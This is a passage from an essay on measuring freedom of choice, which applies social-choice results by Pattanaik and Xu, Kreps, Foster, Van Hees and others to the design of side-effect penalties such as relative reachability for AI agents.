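Relative reachability makes the same assumption, because it gives every state a weight of 1/n. In a deterministic environment with γ = 1, the penalty is the share of states made unreachable. With γ below 1, the penalty also depends on how far away states are, but still not on how much they matter to anyone.

This is close to a measure that the philosopher Hillel Steiner proposed. As Barberà and colleagues describe it, Steiner's measure is the fraction of actions on a given list that a person is free to take. If a plan only takes states away, the relative reachability penalty equals the fall in this fraction, with states in place of actions. For the resident, closing the railway lowers the fraction from 3/3 to 2/3.

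The penalty has one advantage over plain counting. It compares the states one by one, so a new green car can't make up for the lost train. Krakovna and colleagues make a similar argument against a penalty on lost *empowerment*, a measure of how much an agent's actions can determine what happens next. If an agent destroyed a vase and replaced it with something else, the agent's empowerment might not change, and then it would receive no penalty for the vase.

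They also suggest dropping equal weights because, in practice, "we often value the reachability of some states much more than others". Designers could give each state its own weight and learn the weights from human feedback. This applies Klemisch-Ahlert's weighted count to states, and it requires knowing something about what people value.

### Dividing the world into states

Equal weights have another consequence, which is that the penalty depends on what counts as one state. Suppose that the designer records the morning train and the evening train as separate outcomes. There are now four states. Closing the railway removes two of them and costs 2/4, while disabling the blue car costs 1/4. The railway and the resident are the same as before, and only the designer's description has changed. Other descriptions give other answers:

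| How the designer divides the outcomes | Closing the railway | Disabling the blue car |
|---|---|---|
| Red car, blue car, train | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Red car, blue car, morning train, evening train | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Each car by motorway or by back road, and the train | 1/5 | 2/5 |
| Car, train | 1/2 | 0 |

Extra detail doesn't change the fraction of states lost if it applies equally to every outcome. If the description also records whether the resident's hall light is on, there are six states instead of three, and closing the railway removes two of them, which is still 1/3. Detail that applies to only some outcomes can distort the fraction. If instead each of the train's 100 seats is a separate state, closing the railway removes 100/102 of the states and disabling the blue car removes 1/102.

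Some menus have no natural division into options that we could count. Barberà and colleagues point out that a shopper with a budget can usually choose among infinitely many bundles of goods. Pattanaik and Xu later proposed properties that a ranking of infinite menus should have, and ranking menus by volume satisfies them. But volume depends on the scale used to measure the options. Speeds from 50 to 75 kilometres per hour make up half of the range from 50 to 100, but two-thirds of it if we measure the same speeds in minutes per kilometre.

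Researchers working on side-effect penalties have discussed this problem, mostly outside their papers. On the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), Daniel Filan told Victoria Krakovna that reaching a state in the real world clearly wouldn't be feasible if it meant returning every air molecule to its exact position. Krakovna answered that the description should be as coarse as possible while still capturing the differences that matter to people. If it treated everything as one state, the agent couldn't tell a green vase from a red one. Krakovna hoped that an agent trained on tasks that people gave it, such as a household assistant, would learn suitable features, and that designers could define the penalty using those features. Krakovna had not tried to build this and did not know how hard it would be.

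If nobody cares about the colour of a car, applying this advice to the resident gives the last row of the table. The penalty is then 1/2 for closing the railway and zero for disabling the blue car, which is probably what most people would expect. But the advice only determines whether two outcomes should be separate, not how much the difference matters to people. If one commuter cares slightly whether the train leaves in the morning or the evening, the two trains become separate states, and each counts as much as travelling by car.

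Attainable utility doesn't avoid this problem. In *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, contributors expected that most randomly chosen reward functions in the real world would reward particular arrangements of air molecules. The penalty would then mostly measure things that nobody cares about. Limiting the agent to what humans can perceive would exclude the molecules, but it would also exclude some things that matter a lot, such as an invisible poisonous gas.

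Krakovna concluded that a side-effect penalty probably can't be both useful and independent of human values, citing an example from the researcher Stuart Armstrong in which a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. This is worth avoiding if the bucket held a special kind of water that its owner needed, but not if the water was ordinary, and the robot can't tell which by measuring how much the world has changed.

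People disagree about how much this matters. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion suspected that choosing the right description would take about as much human input as learning people's values, in which case designers could learn the values and drop the penalty. Another replied, in effect, that the penalty only has to be easier to specify than all human values, and pointed to a method that infers what people care about from how they have left their surroundings. Krakovna was not certain that the penalty would be easier to specify, but thought that keeping it separate might at least make the agent's reward easier for people to interpret.

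The resident's case suggests that it can be easier. Foster's rule could rank the two plans because commuters don't care about colour, and that one fact is also enough for a designer to merge the two cars. It is much less than a full account of their preferences, though anonymity assumes no information about preferences at all.

### From an order to a penalty

Pattanaik and Xu's theorem establishes that three options offer more freedom than two, and two more than one, but not how much more. An agent needs that amount to weigh a loss of freedom against a reward, so a designer who accepts all three axioms and has settled on a list of options still does not have a penalty.

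The count n itself fits the axioms. So does its logarithm, its square or any other function that rises with n, because they all put menus in the same order. They give very different penalties:

| Measure of a menu with n options | Loss from 3 options to 2 | Loss from 2 options to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| n | 1 | 1 |
| log₂ n | 0.58 | 1 |
| n² | 5 | 3 |
| n / (n + 1) | 0.08 | 0.17 |

Every row except the square is based on an existing measure. Relative reachability uses the plain count. In a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states an agent can bring about. The last row is the average value of the best option when each option's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, which is a simple version of attainable utility.

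Measuring freedom by the number of options, its logarithm or its square ranks menus in the same order, but the choice of measure can change what the agent does. Suppose the resident has three options, and the agent must choose between a plan that certainly removes one of them and a plan with a 50% chance of removing two and a 50% chance of removing none. With the plain count, the expected loss is 1 either way. With the base-2 logarithm, the expected loss is 0.58 for the certain plan and 0.79 for the gamble, so the agent takes the certain loss. With the square, the expected loss is 5 for the certain plan and 4 for the gamble, so the agent gambles.

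A similar gap appears when an option is only partly available, such as a train that runs on half of all days. Foster suggests treating each option as belonging to the menu to a degree v between 0 and 1, which is much like reachability. He conjectures that the natural extensions of the three axioms would lead to adding up f(v) over all the options, where f is some increasing function with f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1. Relative reachability uses f(v) = v, so the penalty for halving the train service is half the penalty for closing the line. With f(v) = v² it would be three-quarters, and the conjecture gives no reason to prefer either function.

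Adjusting β, the weight of the penalty, doesn't solve the problem. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna described the default method as starting with a high β, at which the agent does nothing, and lowering it until the agent begins to act. If the steps are too large, the designer may skip the range in which the agent is both useful and careful. β also multiplies every loss by the same number, so raising it can make the agent more cautious overall, but it can't change whether taking a person's second-last option is as bad as taking their third-last, or nearly twice as bad.

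## Does it matter how different the options are?

Counting gives a choice between a red car and a blue one the same score as a choice between a red car and a train, although the two cars are closer substitutes. Pattanaik and Xu themselves raised this objection. Economists have since tried to build *diversity*, meaning how different the options on a menu are from one another, into freedom rankings. Most hoped to do this without using anyone's preferences.

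### Groups, ranges and extremes

The simplest fix is to group similar options and count the groups. Pattanaik and Xu (2000), in *On diversity and freedom of choice*, start from a list of which pairs of options are similar. They divide each menu into the fewest groups whose options are all similar to one another, then rank menus by the number of groups. The resident's menu has two groups, cars and trains. Closing the railway leaves one group and disabling the blue car leaves two, so plan Q causes no loss by this measure. Lahiri (2001), in *On Diversity and Freedom of Choice*, showed that this is the only rule satisfying three axioms: anonymity, and versions of monotonicity and composition that take the list of similar pairs into account.

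The rule's result depends heavily on where the designer draws the line between similar and dissimilar options. Thirteen trains at ten-minute intervals form seven groups if "similar" means no more than ten minutes apart, four groups if it means half an hour, and one if it means two hours. The rule also ignores degrees of difference. Van Hees (2004) points out in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* that a blue train and a red bus, if they count as dissimilar, offer as much freedom of choice as a blue train and a glass of red wine. If no two options are similar, the rule gives the same result as counting the options.

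Klemisch-Ahlert compares the *ranges* of menus instead. Each option is a point in a space of measurable features, and a menu's range is the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around its points. If departure time is the only feature, the range runs from the earliest train to the latest, and an agent could cancel every train in between without reducing it. Van Hees objects that if opinions lie on a scale from left to right, a country that allows only the two most extreme opinions has, by range, as much freedom of speech as one that allows everything. It also has more than the many Western countries that allow everything except the far right. Klemisch-Ahlert accepts at least part of this, since she thinks freedom of speech depends mainly on which extreme opinions people may express. She also worked out rankings that settle conflicts between range and number of options.

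Ranges require measurements, and similarity is often hard to measure. Biologists would probably agree that a chimpanzee and a bee differ more than a trout and a salmon do, but not that they differ exactly twice as much. Bervoets and Gravel (2006), in *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity*, therefore use only an order of pairs, from most to least different. They impose three axioms:

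- Menus of two options follow the order of the pairs.
- Adding options never makes a menu less diverse.
- If menu A is at least as diverse as B and C together, B and D together, and C and D together, it is at least as diverse as all three together.

Only one transitive ranking meets all three conditions, and it compares menus by their most different pair of options. In Bervoets and Gravel's transport example, that pair is walking and taking the train, so a traveller who can only walk or take the train has a menu as diverse as one who can also cycle and drive. They call this a "veto power" of the two most dissimilar options and regard it as the ranking's main weakness. A side-effect penalty based on this ranking would not penalize an agent for taking away the bicycle and the car.

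### Weighing attributes

Nehring and Puppe look at what the options are like, and not only at how far apart they are. In *A Theory of Diversity* (2002), written about the diversity of species, they score a set by adding up the values of all the attributes that at least one member has:

v(S) = Σ λ(A), over every attribute A that some option in S has

Here λ(A) is the nonnegative weight of attribute A. Each attribute counts once, however many options share it. Suppose the designer gives "by car" and "by rail" a weight of 4 each, and each car colour a weight of 1.

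| What the resident can still use | Attributes present | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Red car, blue car, train | car 4, rail 4, red 1, blue 1 | 10 |
| Red car, blue car (plan P) | car 4, red 1, blue 1 | 6 |
| Red car, train (plan Q) | car 4, rail 4, red 1 | 9 |
| Train only | rail 4 | 4 |

Closing the railway lowers the menu's value by 4, and disabling the blue car lowers it by 1. If the agent then disables the red car as well, the value falls by another 5, because no other option on the menu has the attribute "by car". An option's value depends on what else is on the menu, and the more the menu already contains, the less a new option can add. An exact copy of the red car adds nothing if the red car is already there. Counting options is the special case in which each option has a single attribute that no other option shares and all attributes have equal weight.

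With these weights, a resident who has only a car scores 5 and one who has only the train scores 4, which breaks anonymity. A designer can restore anonymity by giving the train its own attribute with a weight of 1. Independence fails either way, as Pattanaik and Xu thought it should. The blue car adds 1 to the score of a menu with only the red car, but 5 to the score of a menu with only the train.

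Someone has to choose all these weights. In *Diversity*, a handbook chapter, Nehring and Puppe note that n options have 2ⁿ − 1 possible attributes, one for every group of options that might have something in common. For 20 options, that is more than a million. Working out diversity from how different each option is from every other would take far fewer judgements, at most n(n − 1), or 380 for 20 options.

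Nehring and Puppe show exactly when a measure based on pairs of options works. It works for attributes that nest inside one another, like the categories of biological classification, and for attributes that are stretches of a single line, such as weights between 3 and 5 kilograms. It generally fails if three or more options form a ring in which each neighbouring pair shares an attribute that the others lack. Everyday menus contain such rings. For example, a train and a bus need no driving licence, a bus and a car use the road, and a car and a train may both be fast. Nehring and Puppe also construct two menus of four options, with each option described by four yes-or-no features. Every pair in either menu differs in exactly two features, so a measure based on pairs gives both menus the same score, even though the options vary on all four features in one menu and on only three in the other.

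### Van Hees's impossibility results

Van Hees ran into the limits of pairwise difference from another direction. He kept as much as he could of Pattanaik and Xu's axioms and replaced independence with a condition that takes account of distance. He assumed that we know the distance between any two options. *Restricted independence* then has two parts:

- If two menus offer equal freedom and both gain the same option, the menu that was further from that option comes out ahead. If the distances are equal, the menus still tie.
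- If one menu is already ahead and is at least as far from the new option as the other menu is, it stays ahead.

This requires a distance between an option and a whole menu, which can be defined in several ways. The most familiar is the distance to the nearest option on the menu. Combined with anonymity and restricted independence, this definition leads to a contradiction whenever four options are evenly spaced, such as trains that leave at 7, 8, 9 and 10.

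1. By anonymity, {7} and {10} tie. Add the 9 o'clock train to both. It is two hours from 7 and one hour from 10, so {7, 9} beats {9, 10}.
2. Add the 8 o'clock train to both. Its nearest neighbour is an hour away in each case, so {7, 8, 9} beats {8, 9, 10}.
3. Now add the same trains in the other order. Starting again from {7} and {10}, the 8 o'clock train is further from 10, so {8, 10} beats {7, 8}.
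4. Add the 9 o'clock train, which is an hour from its nearest neighbour in both menus. So {8, 9, 10} beats {7, 8, 9}, which contradicts step 2.

Van Hees tried five other distances. Some of his proofs use *composition* conditions, which apply the same idea when different options are added to the menus. Under *weak restricted composition*, adding the more distant of two options to a menu increases freedom more. *Restricted composition* extends this to pairs of different menus.

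| Distance from an option to a menu | Conditions that clash | Why the distance fails |
|---|---|---|
| To the nearest option | Anonymity and restricted independence | It ignores every other option on the menu |
| To the farthest option | Anonymity and restricted independence | The same |
| A mix of nearest and farthest | Anonymity and restricted composition | It ignores the options in between |
| Average, or sum, over all options | Weak restricted composition and insensitivity to small differences | A near-copy at the edge is far from everything else |
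| A mix of nearest and sum | Weak restricted composition and insensitivity to small differences | With enough options, the sum outweighs the nearest |

*Insensitivity to small differences* requires that an option very close to one already on the menu can't add more freedom than an option well away from all of them. Without that condition, adding up the distances between options gives a ranking that meets all the other conditions but has odd results. Suppose trains leave at 7:00 and 9:00, and the railway can add one at 8:00 or one at 6:59. The 8:00 train is 60 minutes from each existing train, 120 in total. The 6:59 train is 1 minute from one and 121 from the other, 122 in total, so by this ranking it adds more freedom than the 8:00 train.

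These results rule out measures in which the freedom an option adds depends only on its distance from the menu in one of these senses, but they don't rule out every measure of diversity. Van Hees names two alternatives. One is the diversity measure in Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (2001), *The Measurement of Diversity*, which satisfies anonymity and strong monotonicity but needs a weaker form of independence. It is equivalent to a measure that the economist Martin Weitzman proposed in 1992, which Nehring and Puppe criticise because an option can add more to a larger menu than to a smaller one.

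The other way to avoid the contradiction is to score menus by their attributes. Each half-hour mark between two trains defines two attributes, such as "leaves before 8:30" and "leaves after 8:30", each with a weight of 1. A menu's score is the total weight of the attributes that at least one of its trains has, so {7, 9} scores 5 and {9, 10} scores 4. Adding the 8 o'clock train brings both to 5. It adds nothing to {7, 9}, because the 7 o'clock train already leaves before 8:30 and the 9 o'clock train already leaves after 7:30, but it gives {9, 10} a way to leave before 8:30. Distance alone misses this difference, because the 8 o'clock train is an hour from its nearest neighbour in both menus. The attribute score avoids the contradiction by giving up restricted independence, since {7, 9} scores higher than {9, 10} before the 8 o'clock train is added but not after.

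### Who decides what counts as similar?

The weights of 4 and 1 were only an illustration. Plan P removes "by rail" and plan Q removes "blue", so plan P is worse exactly when "by rail" has the greater weight. Somebody has to judge which weight is greater, even if they don't assign precise numbers. For a taxi driver in a town that licenses only blue taxis, the colour may matter more than the railway.

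One objection to measuring how different the options are is that designers can't judge similarity without knowing what matters to people. They turned to similarity because they didn't know people's preferences. Any two options differ in endless ways, and somebody has to decide which differences matter, as when dividing the world into states. Nehring and Puppe include only features "deemed relevant in the specific context", and they cite the economist Stefan Baumgärtner's argument that measuring diversity presupposes some form of value judgement.

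Van Hees could reply that preferences affect how valuable freedom is, but not what it consists of. That doesn't help much here, because he takes the distances between options as given without saying where they come from. In a 1999 book, the philosopher Ian Carter instead denied that diversity affects how free a person is. Carter (2004) argues that economists and philosophers have confused freedom with freedom of choice, and that separating them may help to settle whether similarity matters. Peragine and Romero-Medina (2001), in *On Preference, Freedom and Diversity*, let both diversity and the person's preferences count. Cote (2021), in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, argues that these disputes are about what freedom is, and not only about how to measure it.

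Bervoets and Gravel keep only the options that would be best under at least one of the preferences a reasonable person might have, then rank menus by how different the two most dissimilar remaining options are. This removes absurd options such as being beheaded at dawn, but it also means that adding an option can lower measured freedom. If a menu gains a free express bus that every reasonable person would choose over everything else, the bus becomes the only option that counts, and measured freedom falls to that of a menu with one option. Bervoets and Gravel acknowledge this problem and think it limits the ranking's usefulness.

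Similarity does depend on values, as the objection says, but judging it doesn't require knowing a person's full preferences. A weight of 4 on "by rail" is the same for a resident who loves trains and one who hates them. The designer has to know that people care whether they go by rail or by road, and roughly how much, but not which they would choose. This partly answers Sen's challenge about how much an agent must know. The weights work less well for people with unusual concerns, like the taxi driver, because they are based on what the designer thinks most people care about.

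### Similarity in reachability penalties

Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving each state its own weight, which lets a designer treat the train as more important than either car. But no set of weights on single states can reproduce the attribute scores above. The penalty for losing either the blue or the red car while the other remains should be 1, so each car needs a weight of 1. The penalty for losing both should be 6, but their weights add up to 2. Raising each weight to 3 gives the right total but makes the penalty for losing one car three times too large.

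Putting the weights on attributes solves this. The designer tags each state with its attributes, and the penalty adds up the loss of access to each tag:

d(s; s′) = Σ λ(A) · max(R(s′; A) − R(s; A), 0)

R(s; A) is the best chance of reaching any state that has tag A. This measure belongs to the value-difference family, but assigns value to tags instead of states. Based on what the resident can reach, the penalty is 4 for plan P and 1 for plan Q. Tags also avoid the problem that counting has when a designer splits one outcome into many. A hundred seats on the train share the tag "by rail", so the penalty for closing the line is still 4. If departure time matters a little, the tags "morning" and "evening" can have small weights.

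In an appendix, Krakovna and colleagues give a version of reachability that uses similarity directly. It is meant for large worlds, where an agent may be unable to reach an exact state but able to reach one much like it. Reaching a state at distance δ from the target earns partial credit of e^(−δ). Suppose the two cars are 0.1 apart and each is 3 from the train. If plan Q disables the blue car, the resident can still take the red car and earn about 90% credit for reaching the blue one, so the penalty is about 0.03. Plan P, which closes the railway, has a penalty of about 0.32, ten times as much. Losing one near-duplicate therefore adds little to the penalty as long as another remains. But the penalty still averages over states, so if all the duplicates disappear together, each one adds to it. If a hundred train seats are separate states, the penalty for closing the railway is about a thousand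 times the penalty for disabling the blue car.

Choosing how to measure distance is a separate problem. Turner and colleagues tested a crude distance in SafeLife, a penalty that grows with the number of grid cells that differ from the start. On tasks where nothing moved by itself, it kept side effects low, often lower than attainable utility did, because the number of changed cells closely tracked the side-effect score, which the agent could not see. The agent also earned less reward. When new cells kept appearing at random, it wandered and usually earned no reward. Counting changed cells also can't distinguish moving a box from getting it permanently stuck in a corner.

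*State features* are a more deliberate choice. The designer lists variables that describe the world, such as the position of each object, and penalises changes to any variable that the task doesn't concern. *Focused Skill Discovery* (Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen, 2025) uses such variables to train agents to learn skills that each change one variable and leave the rest alone. The agents reached about three times as many states with the same number of skills, and avoided side effects in later tasks without any change to their goal. But the method needs the list of variables in advance, and it measures side effects by counting the other variables that end up different. If the variables are "railway open", "red car works" and "blue car works", each of the construction agent's plans changes one variable, so the plans tie again. The count also treats a small, reversible change to a variable the same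 as a large, permanent one.

Describing options by features makes the number of attribute weights manageable. Ten yes-or-no features describe 1,024 options, which have 2¹⁰²⁴ − 1 conceivable attributes. Nehring and Puppe show that if every relevant attribute is a combination of conditions on single features, the number falls to 3¹⁰, or 59,049. If the weight of a combination is also the product of the weights of its parts, 30 numbers are enough. A designer who uses this shortcut must assume that the value of a feature doesn't depend on the others, but it often does, as when a car's blue colour matters only if the car is a taxi.

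A *learned representation*, like the single number that served as the auxiliary reward in SafeLife, saves the designer from writing the list. Which situations end up close together depends on the network's training. Turner and colleagues also tried replacing the trained network with a random compression of the screen. In the most chaotic task, this earned about as much reward as the trained network and cut side effects by 48%, but it brought little or no benefit in the other tasks. The trained network therefore seems to have captured something useful about the worlds it was trained on. As the number of training worlds grew, side effects tended to rise, though they stayed below those of an unpenalised agent. When the representation was a single number, reward fell too, and Turner and colleagues suspect that one number can't encode so many worlds.

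That network learned to reproduce the screen, where something that matters to people may take up very little space. A closed railway can look much like an open one. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) argues that standard pretraining should be expected to produce "counterfactual collapse", in which a representation loses the differences that determine what an action would lead to. The argument is conceptual and includes no measurements on large pretrained networks. The paper proposes training on the outcomes of many different interventions. A simulator supplies those outcomes easily, but recording them in the real world requires trackers, touch sensors or people to label them.

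Overman and Bayati let the designer choose any scoring function and adjust the strength of the penalty while the agent runs. That deals with the choice of β, but the scoring function still determines which losses are penalized. If a representation merges the red and blue cars, the penalty for disabling the blue one is zero whatever β is, so the agent would disable the taxi driver's car to save a second. Splitting states too finely also distorts the penalty, but every loss is still penalized.

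A designer could guard against bad merges by giving every state a small tag with a weight of, for example, 0.1. Destroying the blue car would then always carry a penalty, even if the designer forgot about colour. But tags on a hundred train seats would add 10 to the railway's weight of 4, so in a world described in fine detail the tags have to be tiny, and they protect the car very little. Asking the resident whether the cars are interchangeable would be better, if agents knew when to ask. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, none of the trained versions learned to ask which contact the user meant when the request was ambiguous, even after training on examples of mistakes. The paper agrees with earlier work that agents have to see examples of clarifying questions to learn this.

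## Can a range of possible preferences replace the unknown one?

The weights of 4 for "by rail" and 1 for a car's colour reflected what a designer thinks people care about. The designer could instead express this knowledge by listing the preferences the resident might have and working out how much the resident would lose from each plan under each preference. Kreps's work on preference for flexibility provides a formula for this, and most of the measures described so far are special cases of it.

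### Kreps's theorem

Kreps studied a person who picks a menu now and one option from it later. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, restate his conditions on how the person ranks menus:

- The ranking covers every pair of menus and is transitive.
- A menu is at least as good as any part of it.
- If adding some options to a menu brings no gain, then adding them to a larger menu that contains the first one brings no gain either.

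The third condition means, for example, that if a blue car is no use to someone with a red car, it is no use to someone with a red car and a train. Kreps proved that, for a finite number of options, a ranking meets all three conditions exactly when some list of *tastes* produces it through the formula

V(A) = Σ μ(s) · max u_s(x)

The sum is over tastes s, each with weight μ(s). Under taste s, option x has value u_s(x), and the maximum is the value of the best option in menu A. If the weights add up to 1, they can serve as probabilities, and V(A) is the average value of the best option. The person ranks menus as if unsure of their future taste.

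The proof builds the tastes from the ranking. The closure of a menu A is A plus every option that would not improve it. For someone who doesn't care about colour, the closure of {red car} is both cars. By the third condition, the closure is as good as A. The proof gives each closure K its own taste, which values the options inside K at 0 and all others at 1. The best value in a menu under this taste is 0 if K contains the whole menu, and 1 otherwise. A menu therefore loses the weight of its own closure and of any other closure that contains it, all of which are better than the menu. If each closure's weight is greater than the total weight of all the better ones, a worse menu always loses more. Small adjustments to the weights make tied menus come out equal.

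Nobody needs to have these tastes in mind, and Dekel and colleagues leave open whether the person foresees them. But the theorem applies even to a designer who wants to leave preferences out. Counting options meets all three conditions, so some list of tastes produces the same ranking as counting.

### A resident with two possible tastes

Suppose a designer thinks the resident is probably a car lover but may be a train lover:

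| Taste | Weight | Red car | Blue car | Train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car lover | 0.6 | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| Train lover | 0.4 | 3 | 3 | 10 |

With all three options, the resident gets their favourite either way, so the menu is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 10. If plan P closes the railway, the train lover has to drive, and the value falls to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 3 = 7.2. If plan Q disables the blue car, the value stays at 10, because the blue car isn't the favourite under either taste. The red car alone is worth 7.2 and the train alone 5.2, but a menu with both is worth 10. Kreps set out to explain this preference for flexibility.

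The loss from removing an option depends on what else is left. Disabling the red car causes a loss of only 0.6 while the blue one still works, but 4.8 once the blue one is gone.

It also depends on the weights. Closing the railway lowers the value for a train lover by 7, so the loss is 7 times that taste's weight, or 0.07 if the designer thinks only one resident in a hundred is a train lover. The same problem arises for the taxi driver who needs a blue car. If a designer gives a weight of 0.01 to a taste that values the blue car at 10 and everything else at 0, the loss from disabling the car is 0.1, and an agent might accept that to save a little time. How to choose the weights is an open question.

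### When every ordering is equally likely

A designer who knows nothing about the resident might give equal weight to all six strict orderings of the three options, with utilities of 3 for the best, 2 for the middle one and 1 for the worst. The full menu always contains the favourite, so it is worth 3. A menu of two options lacks the favourite one time in three, and its best option is then worth 2, so the menu is worth 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 2 = 8/3 on average. A single option is worth 2 on average. The value depends only on the number of options, and each plan lowers it by 1/3.

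Arrow proposed this formula in 1995 as a measure of freedom. Foster shows that it ranks menus by their number of options if all preference orderings are equally likely and an option's utility is the number of options it is at least as good as. If there are n options in all, a menu with k of them has a value of k(n + 1)/(k + 1), so each further option adds less than the one before.

Foster takes this as evidence that the assumptions behind counting are unrealistic. Equal weights imply that a third of commuters prefer one car to the train and the train to the other car. If the designer drops those two orderings and weights the remaining four equally, the loss is 1/2 from closing the railway and 1/4 from disabling the blue car. These weights imply that half of commuters like the train best. If the rest are split evenly between the two colours, closing the railway is worse only when more than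 a third of commuters put the train first.

### What a person's choices reveal about their tastes

A designer can't learn the weights just by watching which menus people choose, because only the product of weight and utility enters the formula. If we change the weights from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.5 each, multiply the car lover's utilities by 1.2 and multiply the train lover's by 0.8, every menu keeps its value. So someone who will probably want a car can rank all menus the same way as someone who is equally likely to want a car or a train but would enjoy the car more.

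Different lists of tastes can produce the same ranking. The six orderings above produce a ranking by number of options, but so do three tastes that each value a different option at 1 and the others at 0. Dekel and colleagues find this troubling, partly because we then can't infer how uncertain a person is from the length of the list.

Dekel and colleagues let menus contain lotteries. Suppose a menu offers the red car or a coin toss between the train and the blue car, and we add a coin toss between the red car and the train. The new toss is useless under the three tastes that each value a single option. Under the six orderings, it helps someone who values the train at 3, the red car at 2 and the blue car at 1, because it is worth 2.5 on average and the other two choices are worth 2. We can therefore tell from a person's ranking of such menus which list of tastes fits. They prove that only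 one list fits if the list is finite and a lottery is worth the average of its prizes under every taste. If one person values extra options whenever another does, the first person's list contains every taste on the second's.

The weights still can't be separated from the utilities without a further assumption. Dekel and colleagues sketch a way to separate them for a diner who doesn't know what they will want to eat but does know how much they will value money. Because money is worth the same to the diner under every taste, it provides a common unit, and the weights can be measured as probabilities. This assumption is harder to accept for a machine that doesn't know which kind of resident it is dealing with, because a car lover may also be richer than a train lover and care less about the fare.

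Dekel and colleagues also allow a larger menu to be worse than a smaller one. Someone trying to eat well may prefer a menu with only a healthy snack to one that also has a sweet, and the formula then gives a negative weight to the taste for sweets. In a correction, Dekel, Lipman and colleagues (2007) showed that two theorems in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* needed stronger axioms, but this doesn't affect the version with only positive weights, which is the one used here.

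### Doing without probabilities

Foster's rule compares menus by their best options under every preference on the list, and it needs no weights. Foster calls what the rule ranks *effective freedom*, and *Notes on Effective Freedom* (Foster, 2010) shows that the rule can rank menus even when the preferences strongly disagree.

His example is Kamala, who watches Bollywood films for the dancing on some nights and for the fights on others. A dance film is worth 5 to her on a dance night and −5 on a fight night. A fight film is worth −3 on a dance night and 3 on a fight night. A mixed film, with some of each, is worth 0 on either night. Her two preferences rank the films in opposite orders, but the dance film and the fight film together offer more effective freedom than either of them paired with the mixed film, however often she is in each mood.

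In the same way, plan Q leaves the resident with more effective freedom than plan P, whatever the weights on the two tastes. But if the taxi driver's taste is on the list, the plans become unranked, because that taste loses under plan Q but not under plan P. A taste held by one person in a thousand has little influence on an average, but it can prevent effective freedom from ranking two plans at all, so an agent with a long list of tastes will often be unable to rank its plans this way.

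Foster also gives a way to rank every pair of menus, by counting the options that each menu makes unnecessary. A menu makes an option unnecessary if, under every preference on the list, it contains something at least as good. Plan Q makes all three options unnecessary, because the red car replaces the blue one, while plan P makes only the two cars unnecessary. This count ranks menus by their best options when the list has one preference, and equals the number of options on the menu when the list includes every possible ordering.

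Effective freedom assumes that people know their taste by the time they choose. Sen proposed a stricter rule for people who have to choose earlier. One menu ranks above another only if it contains a single option that is at least as good as everything in the other menu under every preference. If Kamala has to buy her ticket before she knows her mood, the mixed film becomes valuable, since it is the only one she can't end up hating. A resident choosing a house before knowing where they will work is in a similar position. An agent that protected only the best option under each preference could remove the compromise this resident needs.

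Another way to avoid probabilities is to value a menu by the taste it serves worst. Gorno and Natenzon (2018), in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility*, show that any measure under which larger menus are never worse can be written in this form, even if it breaks Kreps's third condition. A penalty based on such a measure could fail to discourage further losses after the first. Suppose there are three tastes, each valuing a different option at 10 and the rest at 0. The full menu is worth 10, and removing any of these options lowers its value to 0. The agent could then remove a second option without further penalty.

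### Which preferences belong on the list?

Pattanaik and Xu (1998), in *On Preference and Freedom*, use the preferences that a reasonable person could have. Jones and Sugden had proposed this earlier and found that it conflicts with anonymity. Suppose every reasonable person prefers walking home to hopping home. Adding walking to {hop} should increase freedom, since people would choose it, but adding hopping to {walk} should not. {walk, hop} therefore offers more freedom than {hop} but the same freedom as {walk}, so {walk} must offer more freedom than {hop}. Anonymity requires {walk} and {hop} to offer equal freedom.

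Puppe and Xu's *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings* compares menus by their *essential* options, those whose removal would reduce freedom. One way to identify these is to find the options that are best under at least one preference on the list. For the resident with two possible tastes, the red car and the train are essential and the blue car is not. To compare two menus, Puppe and Xu combine them, find the essential options in the combined menu and see which of the two original menus contains more of them. This is ordinary counting if every option is always essential, and ranking by the best option if each menu has exactly one essential option.

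Puppe and Xu show that their ranking can be cyclic, placing one set of options above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first. Suppose nobody would take any of three slow trains if an express were running, but some people would still drive one of two cars.

- The three slow trains beat the two cars, three essential options to two.
- The two cars beat the express, two to one.
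- The express beats the three slow trains, one to none.

This ranking is circular, so no score can match it and no side-effect penalty can be defined as a fall in such a score. An agent that accepted any move up the ranking could replace the express with the cars, the cars with the slow trains and the slow trains with the express, ending up where it started. Kreps's formula avoids this because it gives each menu a single number.

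### When people adapt to what is left

A designer could avoid the question of what is reasonable by using people's actual preferences, but those can change in response to the options. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, gives the example of Bob, who would rather be a doctor than a farmer. A new government bans medical education, and Bob comes to prefer farming. If only his favourite option counts, the ban takes away his freedom at first, but once he prefers farming he seems as free as he was before the ban, a conclusion most philosophers would reject.

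An agent that keeps updating its estimate of people's tastes has the same problem. If the railway closes and half of the train lovers come to prefer driving, the weight on the taste for trains falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and the estimated loss falls from 2.8 to 1.4. The agent has halved its penalty by changing what people want, even though the railway is still closed.

The usual reply is to use reasonable preferences, which still include wanting to be a doctor. Costella finds this unsatisfactory. People disagree about what is reasonable, and a method based on a person's deeper values requires knowing in detail how each value ranks the options, which even that person may not know.

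Costella's own proposal uses the person's actual preferences but changes which options count. Choosing can express who we are, partly through what we turn down. An option adds to this if the person can compare it with their favourite, is not indifferent between the two, and does not think it worse in every respect that matters to them. Bob's adapted preference puts farming first, but some of the things he cares about, such as healing people, could still favour medicine. On the main philosophical accounts of adaptation, people change how much weight they give to each concern or deceive themselves about it, but still rank the options the same way on each concern. Being a doctor therefore still counts, and the ban reduces Bob's freedom whichever preference we use.

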